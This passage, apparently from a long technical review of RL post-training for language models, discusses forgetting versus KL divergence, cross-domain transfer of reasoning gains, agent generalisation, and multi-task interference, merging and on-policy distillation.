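The end point is 20% on each even digit, which has a KL divergence of log(0.20/0.15) ≈ 0.29 from the start. If an SFT dataset instead labels every even picture "0", the network ends with all its probability on that digit, at a divergence of log(1/0.15) ≈ 1.90. Both networks are always right, but the second network's divergence is more than six times as large.

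The filtered distribution is in fact the closest perfect one. Let C be the set of correct answers, π0(C) the starting probability of giving one of them, and π0(·|C) the starting policy with its wrong answers removed and the rest scaled up. For any policy q that gives only correct answers,

KL(q ‖ π0) = KL(q ‖ π0(·|C)) − log π0(C)

The first term on the right is never negative and the last doesn't depend on q, so the minimum is at q = π0(·|C). The paper also proves that repeated policy-gradient steps converge to the nearest perfect policy, even without a KL penalty. The proof requires a family of policies with a geometry that neural networks don't generally have, so it explains a tendency in real models but doesn't guarantee that they converge this way.

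It also requires a reward of 0 or 1. A preference model gives nearly every response a slightly different score, so without a penalty, the only optimal policy is to always give the top-scoring response. This may help explain how RLHF can reduce variety even though it trains on-policy.

*Retaining by Doing* suggests that RL preserves old abilities as long as the starting model already does something close to what the new task needs. It simulated a policy as a mixture of two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task, and compared an SFT-like objective with an RL-like one. The RL-like objective moved the second curve to the new target and left the first almost untouched, while the SFT-like one took probability from the old knowledge. When a single curve had to cover everything, the RL-like objective forgot slightly more, losing 0.70 of the overlap with old knowledge against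 0.64 for the SFT-like one. The RL-like objective also began to forget in the two-curve case when the target was very far away.

### Does divergence on the new task predict the loss?

Staying close to the original model on the new task doesn't guarantee anything about old tasks, which involve other prompts, so the link between divergence and forgetting is an empirical observation. *RL's Razor* plotted forgetting against divergence for the digit network, whose old task was recognising clothes, and found that models trained by RL and by SFT fell on the same curve. The R² of 0.96 that Lambert quotes is for this network, while the R² for the language models was 0.71.

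On the digits, divergence predicted forgetting much better than the size of the weight change (R² between 0.34 and 0.58) or the shift in internal activity (0.52 to 0.55). The best predictor was KL(π0 ‖ π), which averages over the starting model's responses. The reverse, KL(π ‖ π0), which appears in the RL penalty and in the proof above, reached an R² of 0.93. The individual training steps that changed the digit answers most also tended to push the weights in directions that damaged clothes recognition, for reasons that are still unknown.

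The correlation of 0.52 in *Retaining by Doing* is low partly because it pools tasks, so it is a less serious challenge than it looks. The paper's published figures give 18 results, covering two small models, three target tasks and three training methods. Divergences reach 1,255 on Countdown but never exceed about 61 on MMLU or IFEval, so a single line fits all the results badly. Within each task, the same figures give correlations of about 0.90 for MMLU, 0.90 for Countdown and 0.75 for IFEval, though each is based on only six results.

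Even those values mostly reflect the difference between RL and SFT, since RL moved the models little and caused little forgetting. One version of SFT imitated the 70-billion-parameter model, and the other, Self-SFT, imitated the starting model's own correct responses. In four of the six comparisons between them, the version that moved the model further caused less forgetting. On MMLU, for example, the small Qwen model lost 14.0 points at a divergence of 3.0 under Self-SFT, but 11.9 points at a divergence of 9.2 under ordinary SFT. Divergence also isn't comparable across tasks. The small Llama model lost nothing at a divergence of 70.6 under RL on Countdown, but lost 34.6 points at 39.3 under Self-SFT on MMLU.

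### RL itself, or fresh data?

RL differs from SFT in several ways, and researchers disagree about which difference protects old abilities. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (Lai et al., 2025) attributes the protection to how RL weights its responses, while the two forgetting papers both attribute it to on-policy data.

*RL's Razor* compared four training methods on its chemistry task to separate the effect of on-policy data from that of learning from wrong responses. The on-policy methods were GRPO and a simpler method that reinforces correct responses and ignores wrong ones. The other two used fixed data. They were SFT and SimPO, which also learns from wrong responses. Models trained with either on-policy method forgot little, while those trained on fixed data forgot a lot, so learning from wrong responses didn't explain the difference.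 *Retaining by Doing* removed the KL penalty from GRPO, which made little difference except for Llama models on IFEval. It also tested REINFORCE, an older algorithm without GRPO's advantage calculation. Models trained with REINFORCE usually learned less than those trained with GRPO, but in most cases they forgot about as little.

Distillation, in which one model learns by imitating another's output, tests more directly whether RL as an algorithm protects old abilities. If it does, a model trained by SFT on an RL model's responses should forget more than the RL model did. In the digit experiment, a network that learned by SFT from an RL-trained teacher matched the teacher on both the new and the old task. SFT on labels drawn from the closest perfect distribution did even better than RL. In language models, *Retaining by Doing* ran SFT on responses saved from an RL run and found slightly smaller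 gains and slightly more forgetting than with RL. Both tests suggest that the responses a model trains on matter more than the algorithm.

This explanation does not easily account for Self-SFT, which trains a model on its own correct responses, sampled before training. These responses follow exactly the filtered distribution that should be closest to the starting model, yet Self-SFT caused severe forgetting. The likely reason is that it reuses a small, fixed sample of at most five responses per prompt over two passes. When a model trains on fresh responses from itself with no selection, the average update is zero, because E[∇ log π(y|x)] = 0 for responses sampled from π. In reinforcement learning, only selection by the reward changes the model on average, and this effect shrinks as the model succeeds more often. Training on a fixed sample keeps changing the model until it has memorised those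 responses.

An experiment with iterative SFT also supports this reading. This method samples new responses from the current model at the start of each pass through the data. It matched or exceeded ordinary SFT on the target task, with mild or no forgetting. A developer can therefore get most of the protection against forgetting without a full RL algorithm, but the responses still have to come from the model as it changes or from an existing RL run.

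These tests concern the loss of old abilities, so they don't show that fresh data also explains RL's gains on changed rules or new tasks. On those, carefully built SFT data from other sources has done as well as RL.

### What the stability bound proves

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, use the usual objective, reward minus a KL penalty, to compare a policy trained on n prompts with the best possible policy. They prove that the trained policy's average shortfall over all prompts is at most of order n^(−1/2), ignoring logarithmic factors. Four times as many training prompts would roughly halve this bound.

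The proof uses algorithmic stability. If replacing one training prompt barely changes the trained policy's score on any prompt, the policy can't depend much on accidents of its training set. To establish this, Li and colleagues need two strong assumptions:

- **Linear reward.** A fixed function φ(x,y) turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, called features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Training uses the true reward, so the errors of a learned reward model don't enter.
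- **Feature coverage.** The features of every possible prompt and response must lie almost entirely within the directions that the training prompts cover, with a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.

The n^(−1/2) result applies to a policy that has fully optimised the training objective. Stochastic gradient training with T steps adds a term of order T^(−1/8) to the bound, so matching that rate takes about n⁴ steps, which would be roughly 10¹⁸ steps for InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts. The predicted rates held in Li and colleagues' simulations with 24 and 32 features.

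The bound doesn't cover a change of task. It compares performance on the training prompts with average performance over the population they came from, as when a model is trained on some multiplication questions and tested on others. One could define the population to include legal drafting, but feature coverage would then require the multiplication prompts to cover nearly all the features that matter in drafting. That would assume the transfer that the proof was supposed to establish. Li and colleagues also give no corresponding bound for SFT, so their result can't show which method generalises better.

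## Which skills transfer between domains, and where do the gains stop?

RL on mathematics often makes a model better at programming too, but it does little for questions about law or medicine. Several research groups have measured where such gains stop, but they explain the limits differently and would make different predictions about untested domains.

### From maths and code to law and medicine

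Hu and colleagues sort their 16 benchmarks into maths, code and knowledge-intensive reasoning, which covers medicine, law, finance and checking statements against tables. They call maths and code structured because solutions follow definite logical steps in an exact notation. They call knowledge-intensive reasoning unstructured, since answering a question may mean weighing conflicting evidence or finding the relevant lines in a long document.

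Released models that developers had trained on maths, code or both gained an average of 11.1 points on maths and 5.8 on code, but lost 0.3 on knowledge questions. In the controlled runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, RL on maths also improved both maths and code scores, and RL on either maths or code lowered the knowledge score.

RL on knowledge questions improved the model's maths, left its code performance about level and made it worse on the knowledge benchmarks. The model did learn from its training questions, since its average reward on them rose by 71% during the run, compared with 9.7% in the maths run and 21.7% in the code run. But what it learned didn't help with other non-mathematical questions. "Knowledge-intensive reasoning" may therefore cover several domains that have little in common. One released model, trained on finance, fell from 64.2% to 48.4% at checking statements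 against tables.

Hu and colleagues attribute the boundary to how similar the reasoning is between domains. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 1,470 benchmark tasks, and GPT-4o labelled each step of its reasoning as planning, set-up, execution, checking and so on. They then compared label frequencies between domains using the Jeffreys divergence, a symmetric version of KL divergence. The divergence was 0.18 between maths and code, 0.29 between maths and knowledge, and 0.69 between code and knowledge.

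The low value for maths and code is consistent with the transfer between them. But the labels describe how a different, much stronger model solves the tasks. They are also coarse, so planning a proof and planning a legal argument count as the same step. Like gradient overlap, the measure is symmetric, so it can't explain why training on knowledge questions improved performance on maths while training on maths reduced performance on knowledge questions.

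### Six domains with checkable answers

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) divided reasoning more finely, into six domains: maths, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (working out a program's output or input without running it) and questions about tables. They built Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems from these domains with automatic rewards. To measure transfer, they took 3,000 problems from each domain and trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, which had only been pretrained.

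Performance in maths, code and science improved after RL on other domains. Performance in logic, simulation and tables improved little unless the model trained on problems of the same kind. The pattern was very similar at both model sizes. Training on other domains readily raised scores on easier maths and coding tests, but raised them much less on the harder AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition) and LiveCodeBench (a set of contest programming problems).

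This split is more reliable than the individual results behind it. Cheng and colleagues used at most 200 questions per test, and with 200 questions the standard error is about 3.5 points at 50% accuracy. They also chose each run's checkpoint by its average score over all 13 tests, including those outside its training domain. This may make transfer look slightly better than it would for a developer who couldn't use those tests to choose a checkpoint.

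The limit of transfer seems clearest on zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from a list of clues who lives in which house. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on all of Guru scored 39.4%. Three released models, which other developers had trained from the same starting point on maths or mostly scientific questions, scored 1.0% or less. But the scoring gives partial credit, so even a random arrangement should usually earn something. Scores this close to zero suggest that these three models often failed to produce an answer the grader could read.

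The choice of problems within a domain also affects transfer. Cheng and colleagues trained one copy of the 7B model on the full range of maths problems and another mainly on the harder ones. The second copy scored higher than the first on AIME 2024 (21.7% against 15.8%) but lower on HumanEval, a test of short programming problems (73.1% against 82.3%). A developer who selects data only to maximise maths scores could lose coding gains that easier problems would have brought.

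### Separating the prompts from the reward

Both groups focused on RLVR. Comparing it with RLHF is harder because the two usually differ in their prompts as well as their rewards. RLVR runs typically use maths problems, while RLHF runs use open-ended requests. If the RLHF model is better at conversation, either the prompts or the reward could be the reason.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied the prompts and the reward separately. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model that had only been pretrained, with the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts each. The prompts were competition maths problems, questions from the web (mostly scientific) or chat requests. The reward came from either a verifier, which compared the final answer with a reference, or a reward model, which was not given the reference. GPQA tests graduate-level science. The last two columns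 give win rates against versions of GPT-4 in conversation, as judged by another language model. All scores are percentages.

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Before RL* | *71.6* | *58.5* | *43.4* | *4.3* | *26.5* |
| Maths, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 43.4 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 49.0 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
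| Web, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 38.9 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 45.5 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 49.0 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Neither the choice of training prompts nor the choice between a reward model and a verifier made much difference to maths and coding scores. Only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics, yet the chat-trained model nearly matched the maths-trained one on MATH500. Training on maths problems raised the coding score about as much as training on chat requests did. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may already reward correct reasoning, which would explain why it could replace the verifier.

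The reward source and the prompts both affected conversational ability. Switching from the verifier to the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval with maths prompts and 12.7 with web prompts. Responses to a maths problem differ little except in the answer, so a reward model has fewer conversational qualities to reinforce. No verifier can score an open-ended request, so the experiment can't show how much chat prompts would help without a reward model.

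Conversation scores also levelled off lower with the verifier than with the reward model. After 5, 10 and 15 passes through the maths problems, the verifier-trained model scored 27.2%, 29.7% and 29.9% on AlpacaEval. With chat prompts and the reward model, the scores were 42.4%, 45.1% and 61.2%. The verifier run on web questions was still improving when it ended, so it had not clearly reached a ceiling. But General-Reasoner-4B, an earlier model trained with a verifier on 46 times as many web questions, scored only 30.3%.

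### Does chat training cross the boundary?

Differences in testing explain most of the apparent conflict between Yin and colleagues' result and Hu and colleagues' conclusion that gains often don't extend beyond the training domain. Yin and colleagues included no legal, medical or financial benchmarks and measured reasoning almost entirely on maths and code, which Cheng and colleagues also found easy to improve by training on other domains. Hu and colleagues likewise found that less structured training could improve maths.

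GPQA is the closest to a knowledge test among Yin and colleagues' benchmarks, but its scores are too unstable to show transfer. The web-trained verifier run scored 53.5% after five passes and 38.9% after fifteen, and two runs of another configuration that differed only in random seed scored 4 points apart.

The starting model also matters. Yin and colleagues repeated four of the configurations with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which already followed instructions. HumanEval scores ended between 54.3% and 56.7%, close to the starting score of 54.9%. On Arena-Hard, the verifier runs stayed near the starting score of 26.0%, but training on chat prompts with the reward model raised it to 45.9%. The finding about conversation is therefore more consistent across models than the large gains in coding.

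Testing a chat-trained model on Hu and colleagues' legal and medical questions would address the disagreement directly. Their sample includes one released model trained on chat, which lost 4.7 points outside its domain, but it is a single case and was trained with a different recipe.

### Agents in unfamiliar environments

A model acting as an agent chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again, so it can fail in ways that single questions don't reveal. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in five text environments. In WebShop the agent buys a product that fits a description, and in SearchQA it answers questions with a search engine. In TextCraft it crafts Minecraft items, in ALFWorld it does household chores, and in BabyAI it moves around a simple grid.

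Gains carried over to harder tasks in the same environment, but by different amounts. Training the 7B model on easy tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5% in WebShop, but only from 10.4% to 21.1% in SearchQA, perhaps because practice at searching can't fully replace knowing relevant facts.

Transfer to other environments was much weaker. The table shows the 7B model's changes in percentage points, with the training environment on the left.

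| RL on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 |

The average gain was 41.5 points in the training environment and 3.4 elsewhere. Xi and colleagues attribute the differences to three features of the environments.

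- **Required knowledge.** TextCraft and BabyAI need little background knowledge, and the 7B model improved on both after training anywhere else. SearchQA depends on knowledge of the world and hardly improved.
- **Observations.** WebShop and SearchQA both return long texts from which the agent must pick out details. Before training, the model pasted the whole shopping request into the search box. After training on SearchQA, it searched for the key details instead.
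- **Available actions.** BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and the other environments don't. Xi and colleagues conclude that the BabyAI-trained model came to rely on the list, which would explain its fall on WebShop. ALFWorld answers every invalid action with "Nothing happens", so an agent gets no hint about what to correct.

These explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate any of them, and some of its results don't fit. The 3B model trained on BabyAI improved on WebShop, from 15.3% to 28.4%, although it had seen the same action lists. TextCraft and ALFWorld match on all five features that Xi and colleagues recorded, including strict checking of actions and a reward only for success. Yet the 7B model improved on TextCraft after training in any of the other environments, and got worse on ALFWorld in two of four cases. Adding or removing the action list within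 a single environment would better test whether agents depend on it.

### What could explain the boundaries?

Response length is the easiest explanation to rule out for the gains on reasoning tasks. In Cheng and colleagues' single-domain runs, responses grew longer on maths and science but shorter on code, logic and tables. Yin and colleagues' models wrote MATH500 solutions of about the same length before and after RL. After training on easy BabyAI tasks, Xi and colleagues' 3B agent needed 4.2 turns in that environment, down from 10.8. In conversation, the chat-trained model did write longer responses, but it still led the maths-trained verifier model by 77.0% to 62.8% on Arena-Hard after a correction for length and formatting.

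Better answer formatting is harder to rule out as an explanation for the gains. Yin and colleagues checked this on MATH500, where only 1.8% of the starting model's responses had sound reasoning but a badly formatted answer. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20% after training, so most of the gain on MATH500 did not come from fixing the answer format. However, the researchers counted endless repetition and stray formatting text as reasoning errors, and a model can learn to avoid those without getting better at maths.

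For code, format probably explains a large part of the gain. Yin and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter starting model scored 32.9% on HumanEval, while the 4-billion-parameter version scored 58.5%, but the larger model is unlikely to be that much worse at programming. On another coding test, repairing wrongly written line breaks and tabs raised the larger model's score from 9.8% to 43.1%. After RL, both sizes scored around 80% or higher on HumanEval. Format is less likely to explain the results of Hu and colleagues' controlled runs, because their starting model had already learned to write out its reasoning.

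The remaining explanations are a shared reasoning procedure, which Hu and colleagues favour, and knowledge already in the starting model, which Cheng and colleagues favour. Cheng and colleagues suggest that maths, code and science transfer easily because pretraining covers them heavily, but they did not measure that coverage. Maths and code are both structured and common in pretraining data, so either explanation could account for transfer between them.

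Results in the other domains count against both explanations. Logic puzzles and program tracing are highly structured, but training on maths or code improved performance on them only a little, so similar structure isn't enough. Law and medicine presumably appear often in pretraining text, yet Hu and colleagues' maths and code runs did not improve performance on them, so familiarity isn't enough either. Perhaps RL strengthens general habits, such as working in steps and checking the result, that help only when the model can already carry out the steps but makes avoidable mistakes. It may get a medical question wrong because it lacks a fact instead.

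Repeated sampling partly tests the elicitation theory. If RL only brings out what the starting model could already do, that model should catch up given enough attempts. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B caught up with its Guru-trained version at 64 attempts, but the 32B starting model did not within the range tested. On zebra puzzles, the Guru-trained models kept their lead at both sizes. They had trained on such puzzles, so this is evidence that RL can teach a new skill, or at least a new answer format, but not that the skill transfers.

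Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, found a similar limit when they tested new combinations of familiar parts. After a first round of SFT, RL raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy from 11.9% to 18.5% on commands that needed longer action sequences than those in training. The gain was mainly in the first answer, since the SFT model did about as well when given more attempts.

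The choice of models limits all these explanations, because most of the controlled runs on maths, code and agents used Qwen models or models derived from them. Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which even random or incorrect rewards improved Qwen models' maths, with much weaker effects in other model families. Some of the easy transfer to maths may therefore be peculiar to Qwen models.

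## What happens when many tasks are trained into one model?

Most of the experiments so far trained a model on one domain at a time, but a released model has to handle all its domains at once. Developers have three main ways to train such a model. They can mix the tasks throughout training, train on the tasks one after another, or use RL to train a separate copy of the model on each domain alone and then combine these specialists. All three can produce interference, in which training on one task lowers performance on another trained task.

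### Mixing and sequencing

Zhu and colleagues compared mixed and sequential training for both SFT and RL, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The sequential runs trained on maths, then science, then code, then logic. The table shows changes from the starting model, in percentage points.

| Training | Maths | Science | Logic | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, mixed | +1.5 | +4.0 | +3.0 | +1.0 |
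| SFT, in sequence | −4.9 | −3.8 | −22.0 | −0.7 |
| RL, mixed | +2.1 | +8.3 | +6.0 | +0.7 |
| RL, in sequence | +3.5 | +14.4 | +12.0 | +2.3 |

The relative averages quoted earlier (−23.1% for SFT and +24.9% for RL) come from the sequential runs. SFT worked acceptably when the tasks were mixed, so imitation alone doesn't cause the collapse.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the collapse to conflict between tasks. SFT on maths alone cut the logic score from 31.0% to 15.0%, and SFT on science alone cut it to 10.0%. But logic was the last stage, so no later training could have overwritten it. SFT on logic alone raised the score to 35.0%, yet the sequence left it at 9.0%. The earlier stages must have left the model unable to benefit from the logic data, and conflict in the usual sense doesn't explain why. The comparison with RL is also confounded, because SFT used different maths and code data and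 a learning rate more than three times as high.

### Do zero-sum advantages keep tasks apart?

Zhu and colleagues also offer a theory of why RL tasks coexist. It starts from the fact that the advantages in a GRPO group always sum to zero, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward.

Let S_k be the gradient of the log-probability of response k, let S̄ be the average of these gradients over the G responses in a group, and let δ_k = S_k − S̄. The GRPO gradient is then

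g = (1/G) Σ A_k S_k = (S̄/G) Σ A_k + (1/G) Σ A_k δ_k = (1/G) Σ A_k δ_k

In RL, whatever all the responses have in common cancels out of the gradient, leaving only the differences between them. In SFT, every response has a coefficient of 1, so the common part stays in the gradient, where it can conflict with the common part from another task. Zhu and colleagues conclude that RL leaves the updates for different tasks nearly orthogonal, so a small step for one task barely affects another.

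They support this with two upper bounds on the average inner product between the gradients of tasks i and j. For SFT the bound is M_i · M_j, where M is the typical length of a response's gradient. For RL it is V_i · V_j, where V is the typical length of the differences δ_k. They measured lengths of about 7.1 for the SFT gradients and about 0.01 for the RL differences, so the bound is far lower for RL.

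However, these bounds limit the size of the inner product, not the angle between the gradients. An RL gradient is no longer than V on average, so the bounds would still hold if two tasks' gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions. They imply only that each step does little damage.

The zero-sum property may also matter less than the theory suggests. As noted in the comparison of RL and SFT, the average of S_k is zero when a model samples responses from its own distribution. Subtracting the mean reward therefore reduces noise but doesn't change the direction of the average gradient for a prompt. On-policy sampling probably accounts for most of the effect. The average of S_k is only approximately zero in these runs, because Zhu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens.

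### Unequal gradients

Gradients at right angles can still differ greatly in length. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on contest programming, Countdown, maths problems and financial questions about tables, sampling each task equally often. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the squared length of the programming gradient was up to 15 times that of the maths gradient. In a second mixture, made up of three maths datasets, the squared gradient length for simple arithmetic was up to 33 times that of the others.

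If the squared length of one task's gradient is 33 times that of another's, the gradient itself is about 5.7 times as long. If the two gradients are at right angles, their sum has a cosine of 0.99 with the longer one and 0.17 with the shorter. The longer gradient doesn't reverse progress on the other task, but both tasks have to use the same learning rate, and a rate low enough to keep arithmetic stable may be too low for the harder problems.

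This is hard to justify, because the tasks with large gradients weren't always the ones improving fastest. Wu and colleagues measured improvement by comparing the average training reward just after a given step with the average just before it. Programming had one of the lowest gains, and arithmetic had almost stopped improving halfway through training, although its gradients remained the largest. When they sampled tasks with larger gradients more often, the average test score fell in five of six comparisons, by between 0.4 and 3.7 points. Differences in reward, advantage size and response length didn't explain why some tasks had larger gradients.

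These experiments establish that the gradients are imbalanced. Wu and colleagues did not train a version with equalised gradients, so their results don't show how much the small-gradient tasks would have gained from it.

An older method, PCGrad, deals with the direction of gradients instead of their length. Yu and colleagues introduced it in 2020 under the name gradient surgery. When two tasks' gradients have a negative inner product, PCGrad removes the part of each that opposes the other:

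g_i ← g_i − (⟨g_i, g_j⟩ / ‖g_j‖²) · g_j

For example, the gradients (2, 1) and (−1, 1) have an inner product of −1. PCGrad changes the first to (1.5, 1.5), which is orthogonal to the second. If the gradients are already nearly orthogonal, PCGrad changes almost nothing.

### Damage that the whole gradient doesn't show

Training one model on a sequence of RL tasks did serious damage even though the gradients looked orthogonal. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on code, then maths, then question answering, then creative writing. They also trained four specialist models and one model on a mix of all four domains. The table shows test scores.

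| Domain | Start | Specialist | In sequence | Mixed | Sequence plus more maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 43.2 | 66.8 | 57.7 | 64.8 | 66.0 |
| Code | 29.6 | 52.7 | 50.5 | 48.6 | 51.1 |
| Question answering | 60.6 | 63.3 | 62.3 | 62.1 | 62.5 |
| Creative writing | 82.4 | 86.2 | 86.5 | 87.0 | 86.0 |

The maths score was 66.5 after the maths stage. It fell by 6.6 points during the question-answering stage and by another 2.2 during the creative-writing stage. The final score was still 14.5 points above the starting model's, so the sequence would look like a success if compared only with that model.

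How one task affects another depends on what the model has already learned. When Ding and colleagues trained the starting model on question answering alone, its maths score rose from 43.2 to 55.3. When they did the same kind of training after the maths stage, the score fell from 66.5 to 59.9. Researchers therefore can't use a transfer matrix measured from the starting model to predict the effect of training on a sequence of tasks.

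Across the whole model, the cosine between the maths and question-answering gradients stayed near zero during mixed training. Ding and colleagues therefore looked at individual neurons. In each layer, they picked the 10% of neurons that each specialist had changed most and the 10% that were most active on each domain. They measured overlap as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The most active neurons for maths and question answering had an overlap of 0.515, so the two domains shared about two-thirds of them. The most changed neurons had an overlap below 0.19 for every pair of domains. Ding and colleagues call this overlap weak, but two random sets of that size would have an overlap of only about 0.05.

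Among the neurons that both specialists had changed strongly, code and maths training pushed in similar directions. Maths and question answering pushed in opposite directions in layers 3 to 6 and in similar directions in layers 14 to 21. Opposing and agreeing layers can cancel out, so a cosine near zero for the whole model may hide a conflict in a few layers.

Curvature is another reason why the cosine can mislead. If later training moves the weights by δ, the change in the maths loss is

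ΔL = ⟨g, δ⟩ + ½ δᵀ H̄ δ

Here g is the gradient of the maths loss before the move, and H̄ is a weighted average of the loss's curvature along the path. Once maths training has converged, g is small, so the first term is small whatever the direction of δ. The increase in maths loss then depends mostly on how sharply the loss curves upwards in that direction, so even a small move can raise it a lot if the curvature is high.

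Ding and colleagues tested their account by undoing part of the question-answering update. They chose neurons that were active in both domains and that question-answering training had pushed strongly in the opposite direction to maths training. Reverting 1.3% of the units recovered 20% of the lost maths accuracy, while reverting a random 1.3% recovered none. Reverting 9.8%, including attention weights, recovered 57% and lowered question-answering performance by only 0.13 points. This is good evidence that much of the damage was concentrated in a small part of the model, although 43% of the loss remained.

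The evidence on curvature is weaker. Before the question-answering stage, the maths loss curved 4.5 to 7.4 times as sharply in the selected direction as in random ones, but by the end of that stage the measured curvature was negative. All these results come from single training runs. Phi, a model from another family, lost maths ability in the same way, but less of it.

A short additional round of RL on maths brought the score back to 66.0, so training on question answering and creative writing had probably made the skill harder to use without erasing it.

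### Why do the two sequences disagree?

The maths score held up through three later training stages in Zhu and colleagues' sequence, but not through two in Ding and colleagues'. Model size is unlikely to explain the difference, because Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Ding and colleagues' model is between those sizes.

Zhu and colleagues ran their first experiments with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. LoRA might have limited the damage from training in sequence, but the result holds without it. When they trained all the parameters, sequential RL gained an average of 10.2 points across six benchmarks, compared with 9.3 for the specialists.

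The kind of reward doesn't explain much either. In Ding and colleagues' training sequence, a language model scored the creative writing, but that stage accounted for only a quarter of the fall in maths performance.

The choice of tasks matters. Zhu and colleagues report that an RL model trained on games such as Sudoku and mazes interfered with both maths and code when they merged the models. Their four main tasks were all reasoning tasks, with no open-ended writing. But one of the four was science questions, which are fairly close to question answering, so the type of task may not be the whole explanation.

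The models also differed in how much maths they learned. Zhu and colleagues' fully trained 1.5-billion-parameter specialist rose from 82.0% to 87.4% on its main maths benchmark. Ding and colleagues' model gained 23 points on its own harder set, partly from the code stage, so it had a larger gain to lose. Ding and colleagues also trained each stage until it converged and kept the checkpoint that did best on the current domain, without considering earlier domains. The order of tasks also differed, with code and logic following maths in only one of the two sequences. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. Running the same four tasks in several orders, with a fixed amount of training for each task, would be a useful start.

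### Adding specialists together

If RL updates don't interfere, a developer should be able to train a separate specialist model for each task and add up their weight changes. The combined model should keep each specialist's gains and any transfer between the tasks.

Zhu and colleagues merged specialists trained with RL and report that the merged 1.5-billion-parameter model retained 94% of the specialists' scores. This figure overstates how much of the RL improvement survived, because the starting model already had about 77% of those scores without any RL. The merged model kept about 71% of the specialists' gains, and at 7 billion parameters it kept only about half. Merging SFT specialists was far worse and left the model below its starting point. RL updates therefore interfere with each other, but much less than SFT updates do.

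Training the merged RL models on 5% of the original number of samples repaired them, much as the short round of maths training had repaired Ding and colleagues' model. Merged models of both sizes then slightly outperformed their specialists on average.

### Distilling several specialists into one student

Specialists can also serve as teachers. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe a method called multi-teacher on-policy distillation, which has three stages.

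1. Developers give a pretrained model SFT on a broad set of examples. All the later models start from this one.
2. They make a copy for each domain and train it with RL, using whatever reward and settings suit that domain. The copies become the specialists, and their weights are then frozen.
3. They train another copy, the student, on prompts from all the domains. The student writes a response to each prompt, the specialist for that domain assigns a probability to every token in the response, and an update moves the student towards the specialist.

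The third stage looks like RL, but each token receives its own advantage:

A_t = log π_specialist(y_t) − log π_student(y_t)

Both probabilities depend on the prompt and on the tokens before y_t. Suppose the student works out 17 × 24 and writes that 17 × 4 = 58. If the student gave "58" a probability of 30% and the maths specialist gives it 3%, the advantage is log(0.03/0.30) = −2.3. If the student gave the correct "340" earlier in the same response 80% and the specialist gives it 90%, that token's advantage is +0.12. In the earlier GRPO example, both tokens received the same advantage, −0.58. (The probabilities are invented.)

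The student in this method learns from its own current responses, so its training also uses the fresh on-policy data that seemed to limit forgetting. If one specialist's RL run fails, the developer can restart it without touching the others.

Ma and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-30B-A3B in maths, instruction following and software engineering. They scored each model by the share of the specialists' gain over the SFT model that it kept, so the SFT model scores 0 and the specialists score 1. The student scored 0.937, compared with 0.882 for mixed RL and 0.775 for sequential RL. The sequential run trained instruction following first, then maths, then software engineering. Instruction following kept 98% of its gain, but maths kept only 57%. Maths also declined during the software stage, so interference isn't limited to Ding and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model.

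The lead over mixed RL is less secure. More than three-fifths of it comes from solving eight more problems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks that each model attempted once. The student also needed far fewer samples in the third stage than mixed RL did, but that count excludes the roughly 500,000 responses used to train the specialists.

The specialists have to be closely related to the student. When Ma and colleagues replaced the maths specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a larger model that was better at maths, the student's average maths score ended at 48.6%, slightly below where it had started. With the original specialist, it reached 58.4%. The larger model's token probabilities initially diverged from the student's by about 0.19 per token, compared with 0.04 for the original specialist. A variant of the loss that used the teacher's 64 most likely tokens worked well with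 the original specialist, but with the larger model it left the student below 1% on both maths tests.

The method also worked on MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model made by Xiaomi, where many of the researchers work. The student matched or slightly exceeded its specialists on five of seven benchmarks and scored 0.8 and 2.2 points lower on the other two.

### Short answers receive little training

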